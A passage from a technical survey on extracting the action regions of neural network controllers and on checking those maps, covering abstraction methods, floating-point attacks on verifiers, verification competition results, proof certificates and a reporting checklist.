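| Digits (MNIST) | 4 of 500 | 0.031 | 48.2% | 62.5% | 72.6 s |
| Objects (CIFAR-10), weaker of two results | 4 of 500 | 0.031 | 1.8% | 50.8% | 88.0 s |

In the last row, the outer approximation is nearly the whole box, so the method left almost all of the box undecided. A baseline that split only the inputs did even worse, with an inner ratio of zero in all 108 runs despite making about ten times as many splits. Albool and Shoukry did not compare their method with PREMAP or INVPROP, which handle only ReLU networks, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better. A ReLU version would also need different scores, because splitting a ReLU at zero removes its whole share of the gap rather than three-quarters of it.

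They also applied the method to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, and computed sets of starting states from which it falls up to 20 steps later. These results are guaranteed only for a linear approximation of the robot's dynamics, not for the simulator.

### Policies trained to be easy to extract

Someone who can still choose how to train the controller can avoid most of this work. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the state space into a grid of small cells before training. The network receives the limits of the current cell instead of the exact state, so it chooses the same action everywhere in the cell. Running the network once per cell gives the exact map, without computing bounds or leaving boxes undecided, however large the network is.

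The grid has to be fine enough for good control. Finer cells gave better rewards in cart-pole and in Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, but cell size made almost no difference for a pendulum. With the finest cells, the rewards eventually matched those of ordinary training.

Fine cells make it harder to follow the system over time. The Mountain Car analysis covered 1.3 million cells in about 19 minutes. The cart-pole cells were 0.001 wide in every variable, which gives about 8 million combinations of position and angle even without the two velocities. The check reached its cap of 10 million cells after about four hours, so Jin and colleagues verified the safety property only for the part they had explored.

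Far fewer cells can suffice if the action varies linearly within each one. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, train a network that outputs the coefficients of a linear formula for each cell. The formula then computes a continuous action, such as a force, from the exact state. They increased the number of cells until the controller reached a set reward:

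| Task | State variables | Cells with a linear formula | Cells with a constant action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with continuous force | 4 | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 |

Extracting the formulas took less than 0.05 seconds, and the rewards and resistance to noise were comparable to those of ordinary networks. Training took about 6% longer for cart-pole and 11% longer for the quadrotor. Verifying the cart-pole controller took 151 seconds, while two tools for ordinary networks could not complete it.

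The same idea could work for a short list of actions if the network gave each action one linear score in each cell. Each action's region within a cell would then be a polytope that one could write down directly from the scores' coefficients.

Performance dropped only slightly in these tests, but the action can change abruptly at the border between cells, and a harder task may need many more cells. The approach also can't explain a controller that is already in use, because retraining it produces a different policy with its own action regions.

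### Grouping states by chosen conditions

In planning problems, the state often consists of whole numbers, such as positions on a grid, and the conditions that matter may be known in advance. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2021) starts from a list of linear conditions, called predicates, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. All states that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state, so m predicates give at most 2^m abstract states.

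For every two abstract states A and B and every action a, a solver looks for a state in A where the policy takes a and the system moves into B. If one exists, the program adds a transition from A to B. If no chain of transitions leads from the starting states to an unsafe state, the policy is safe. A chain that reaches an unsafe state may be a false alarm, because one transition can end at a different state within an abstract state than the one where the next transition begins.

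To save time, the program first tries easier checks, such as whether the policy ever takes action a in A. This is the same check as in the box search, except that A has slanted sides. A faster test lets the whole-number variables take fractional values. If there is no solution even then, the transition is impossible.

The choice of predicates determines how useful the groups are. For the two-input policy, the predicates x2 > 0.375 and x1 + x2 > 0.75 create four groups, each with a single action. The predicate x2 > 0.5 alone creates two groups, each containing both Left and Right states. Vinzent and Hoffmann assume that the user supplies the predicates and leave finding them automatically to future work. An approximate map of the action regions could suggest good predicates.

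They tried the method on Racetrack, a driving game on a grid, and describe the result as a feasibility study. The method assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, so it would not cover the faulty cart-pole hardware that Bacci and Parker modelled.

### Choosing a description

The numbers of inputs in the table are rough guides based on the experiments and scaling estimates, not fixed limits.

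| Inputs | Required output | Undecided states | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | regions to follow through the dynamics | acceptable near boundaries | boxes |
| 2 to 5, few ReLUs | exact regions | not acceptable | list of linear pieces or decision tree |
| up to about 8, narrow layers | short rule | acceptable where rules overlap | inverse abstraction |
| dozens or more | polytopes inside or around one region | acceptable, sometimes over most of the region | preimage methods with neuron splits |
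| up to 12, if retraining is possible | exact action or formula for each cell | not acceptable | policy trained to be constant or linear on each cell |
| whole-number planning states | safety proof over many steps | acceptable, with possible false alarms | predicate abstraction |

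## Checking an extracted map before relying on it

A map of action regions is usually a list of labelled boxes. The labels apply to the network file that the analysis program read, and their proof usually assumes exact arithmetic. The list can have gaps, and the installed controller can behave differently from the file. A user can find most of these faults without repeating the branch-and-bound search.

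### Gaps and overlaps

Every state in the analysed region should belong to exactly one box, so the volumes of the certified and undecided boxes should add up to the volume of the region. For the two-input policy with a precision limit of 0.25, the "always Left" boxes have an area of 0.3125, the "never Left" boxes 3.0625 and the undecided boxes 0.625. These add up to 4, the area of the square. If a program silently drops the undecided boxes, the total is 3.375, or 84.4% of the square. Subtracting the listed boxes from the region and adding whatever remains as undecided repairs the map.

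A total above 100% means that some boxes overlap. This can happen when someone combines separate runs for each action, or resumes a search from the undecided boxes without removing their old entries from the list. Cutting one box along the edges of the other and deleting the duplicate piece removes the overlap.

An overlap can also hide a gap of the same volume, so overlaps need their own test. Two boxes overlap if, for every variable, the larger of their lower limits is below the smaller of their upper limits. If no two boxes overlap, all of them lie inside the region, and their volumes add up exactly to the region's volume, then no state is missing. Boxes include their edges, so a missing state would have a small patch of missing states around it, and the total would fall short. The program should add the volumes as exact fractions, because rounding could hide a thin gap.

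Shared faces have no volume, so they don't affect the total. They still matter because the search cuts at round numbers, and rounded measurements often fall exactly on those cuts. If a sensor reports x2 to two decimal places and all values are equally likely, about one state in 200 lies on the cut at x2 = 0. Each box can include its lower faces and exclude its upper ones, except those on the edge of the region, so that such a state isn't counted twice. If only one of the two boxes beside a cut is decided, that box should include the shared face, because its bounds also hold there.

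### Differences from the deployed controller

The software around a network often rescales measurements before passing them to the network. If the analysis omits this step, the map is correct for the network's inputs but wrong for the system's states. Suppose the deployed software halves x2 before passing it to the two-input policy. At the state (0.8, 0.5), the map gives Left, which scores 1.3 against 1.05 for Right. But the network receives (0.8, 0.25), where Right scores 1.3 and Left scores 1.05, so the controller takes Right.

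Comparing the map with the deployed controller's actions on raw sensor values reveals this kind of fault. Small rounding errors cause disagreements only close to a boundary between actions, so disagreements deep inside certified boxes suggest another cause, such as missing preprocessing.

Each kind of preprocessing has its own repair:

- For scaling, add a layer that applies the same formula in front of the network, or convert the edges of the boxes to the system's units.
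- For clipping to the range from p to q, add two ReLUs per variable: clip(x) = p + ReLU(x − p) − ReLU(x − q).
- For a sensor that rounds to steps of size h, widen each box by h/2 on every side before bounding the margin. The rounded measurement then always lies inside the widened box.
- For quantised weights, which use fewer digits to save memory, analyse the quantised network instead of the original.

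The map can give the wrong action at a tied state if the analysis and the deployed code break ties differently. The strict tests leave tied states undecided, so the risk comes from a relaxed test that accepts a bound of exactly zero. Random samples almost never hit a tie, so a tester has to construct one. Both actions score 0.875 at (0.5, 0.375), so the deployed code's choice there shows which rule it follows. If the analysis used a different rule, the boxes that relied on it go back on the undecided list.

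Rounding the scores can turn a line of ties into a strip. If the deployed controller rounds each score to the nearest multiple of 0.125, the two actions tie at every state where x1 < x2 and x1 + x2 is between 0.6875 and 0.8125. If ties go to Right, the controller takes Right in the half of this strip where the exact policy takes Left.

### Rounding errors in the proof

Ordinary floating-point numbers have the same problem on a smaller scale. *TAO* (2025) sets out the standard model, in which each addition or multiplication returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. For single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Over m operations, the factors combine into 1 + θ, with

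|θ| ≤ m·u / (1 − m·u)

In a neuron with 64 inputs and a constant, each term passes through at most 65 roundings, so the computed sum can be wrong by up to 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. The factor would be 0.34 with bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a u of 2⁻⁸, if the hardware also added the terms in that format.

Rounding errors affect both the verifier and the controller. The verifier rounds its bounds, so it can compute an upper bound just below zero when the true bound is just above zero. The controller rounds its scores, so it can choose a different action from the one the exact network would choose. In the two-input policy, when x1 = 0.375 and x2 = 0.375 + 2⁻²⁵, Left's exact score is 0.75 + 2⁻²⁵, which is higher than Right's 0.75. Single precision rounds Left's score to 0.75, so the actions tie.

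Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such errors into false guarantees. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to certify that no small change to an image would alter a classifier's answer. Their attack had three steps:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the classifier closest to a different answer.
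3. Add tiny random changes until the classifier, running on real hardware, gives a different answer.

In a test on 64 images with five ways of computing the same network's convolutions, the guarantee failed in 82 of the 320 cases. It failed for 32 images with a fast algorithm called Winograd, and for eight with matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor. A certificate can therefore hold for one implementation of a network and fail for another.

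False certificates were harder to get from CROWN, because its looser bounds could not certify cases that pass only narrowly. It certified none of the 32 darkened digit images. But it wrongly certified a network that Jia and Rinard designed themselves. They set one neuron so close to switching on that rounding alone could activate it, and all five implementations gave wrong answers on inputs inside the certified range.

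Mapping often produces boxes that pass the test only narrowly, even if nobody is attacking the verifier. The search keeps splitting boxes beside the boundary until they pass, so many of the final boxes have bounds close to zero. Small controllers have an advantage over image classifiers because they usually consist of plain weighted sums, which the error formula covers regardless of the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

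Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also built networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. They used numbers of very different sizes to exploit rounding in the verifier's own optimisation solver. For example, in double precision, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ gives 0, while (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1.

ReluVal accounts for the verifier's rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. To cover the controller's errors as well, the analysis can widen each neuron's limits by the error from the formula. Requiring a small safety margin is not enough. One of Jia and Rinard's attacks succeeded even though the score started 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ on the safe side, and a malicious designer can rescale the scores to exceed any fixed margin. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations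 a verifier's results cover. They also suggest quantising the computation so coarsely that the controller and the verifier get identical results.

Another option is to verify the controller's program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports tests of general software verifiers on 912 such problems. With 15 minutes per problem, most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong.

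### Wrong answers in the verification competitions

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives some idea of how often tools make mistakes. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. If tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation must supply an input that produces it.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same input could violate a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, exactly and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the count of incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV, another verifier. Some of these results may have been correct proofs, because a tolerance can make a true property count as violated.

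*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains how the 2026 rules address this. The organisers run every submitted input in one fixed software version. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the input still earns full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

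On the 3,373 problems in the 2026 main track, the organisers counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN (the winner), 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure false proofs alone. Agate, a new tool, had 955, and its developer attributes part of its poor performance to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

A low count doesn't prove that a tool is sound, because a false proof can go unnoticed if nobody finds a violation. Two sets of test problems are designed to expose false proofs. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas with known answers, and SoundnessBench includes violations that are hard to find with standard attacks. Some tools have their own safeguards. ACT compares sampled runs of the network with its computed bounds, and PyRAT's developers say that its results on ordinary processors account for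 floating-point errors.

### Rechecking the final boxes

A map is easier to check than the search that produced it. Each label depends only on the network and the box, so a checker can ignore how the search chose its cuts, which boxes it tried first and what results it reused. The checker has to confirm that the boxes cover the region and that the bounds prove the label of each certified box. The finest search on the two-input policy bounded 2,041 boxes, but a checker has to bound only the 621 it certified.

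The second tool can use a simpler method. If its bounds fail to decide a certified box, the label may still be right, and the tool can cut the box further. For example, interval bounds cannot decide the lower half of the square in one piece, but they can after cuts at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5. A short program can compute these bounds with exact fractions, since every stored weight is an exact binary fraction. This removes rounding errors from the proof, but the proof must still allow for the controller's own rounding.

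The original tool can also save the numbers that make a bound easy to confirm. For a linear program, these are multipliers that combine its inequalities into the desired bound. Take the lower half of the square again, with L and R for the outputs of Left's and Right's ReLUs:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| L − x1/3 − x2/3 ≤ 2/3 | 1 |
| x1 − x2 − R ≤ 0 | 1/3 |
| −R ≤ 0 | 2/3 |
| x2 ≤ 0 | 2/3 |

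Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels x1 and x2 and leaves L − R ≤ 2/3. The margin for Left, R + 0.75 − L, is therefore at least 1/12, so the controller chooses Left everywhere in the box. The checker doesn't need a solver. As *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out, it confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the multiplied left sides add up to the required expression, and that the multiplied right sides add up to no more than the required limit. It must also confirm the input limits used to draw each ReLU's triangle.

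Marabou produces proofs of this kind for whole searches. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes them as trees in which each branch is a split and each leaf contains the multipliers for one case. Checking a tree takes only simple arithmetic, without division, and a faulty leaf triggers a warning. But the proofs can be very long, and no known method keeps them short for every network.

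The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a separate checker for Marabou's proofs, written in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving them correct. In *TorchLean* (2026), external solvers supply the bounds, and the proof assistant Lean recomputes the steps and accepts only bounds that match.

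Checking proofs has already exposed errors. In the tests of *PICID* (2025), a proof-producing verifier, an independent checker rejected the proofs for two properties that only PICID had reported as true. In a third case, PICID reported a proof although Marabou had found a violation, and the checker flagged missing steps. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) cut checking time by 30% to 88% by removing unnecessary facts from proofs, but this made verification itself 7% to 20% slower. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, though its organisers list this as a long-term goal, so for now a user may have to recheck the boxes directly.

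### A checking procedure

Someone who receives a map can start with the fastest checks:

1. Test the boxes for overlaps and add up their volumes, including the undecided ones.
2. Draw random states from every certified box and run the deployed controller on them, starting from raw sensor values. Add the corners and the states where the margin is closest to zero, because random samples tend to miss these.
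3. Recompute the bounds of all certified boxes with a second tool that shares no code with the first and rounds outward or uses fractions.
4. Repeat the search with a finer precision limit. The undecided volume should shrink, and no state may change from "always" to "never" or back.

Another useful check is to run the original tool on a policy with a known answer. The two-input policy works well because the limits on Left's share must always include 14.6%.

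### What to report

A map's producer should give its users enough information to run these checks:

- the exact network file, and every step between the sensors and the network
- the region analysed, with the range and unit of each variable
- the full list of boxes, including undecided ones, and the share of the volume under each label
- the precision limit and any scaling applied before measuring the boxes
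- the rule for ties and for states on shared faces
- the bounding method, the software version, the number format and how the program rounds
- the controller software and hardware that the guarantee covers, and the allowance for their rounding errors
- the checks performed, the tools used and any boxes that the second tool could not confirm
- the model of the dynamics, with its known errors, if the map feeds into an analysis of reachable states
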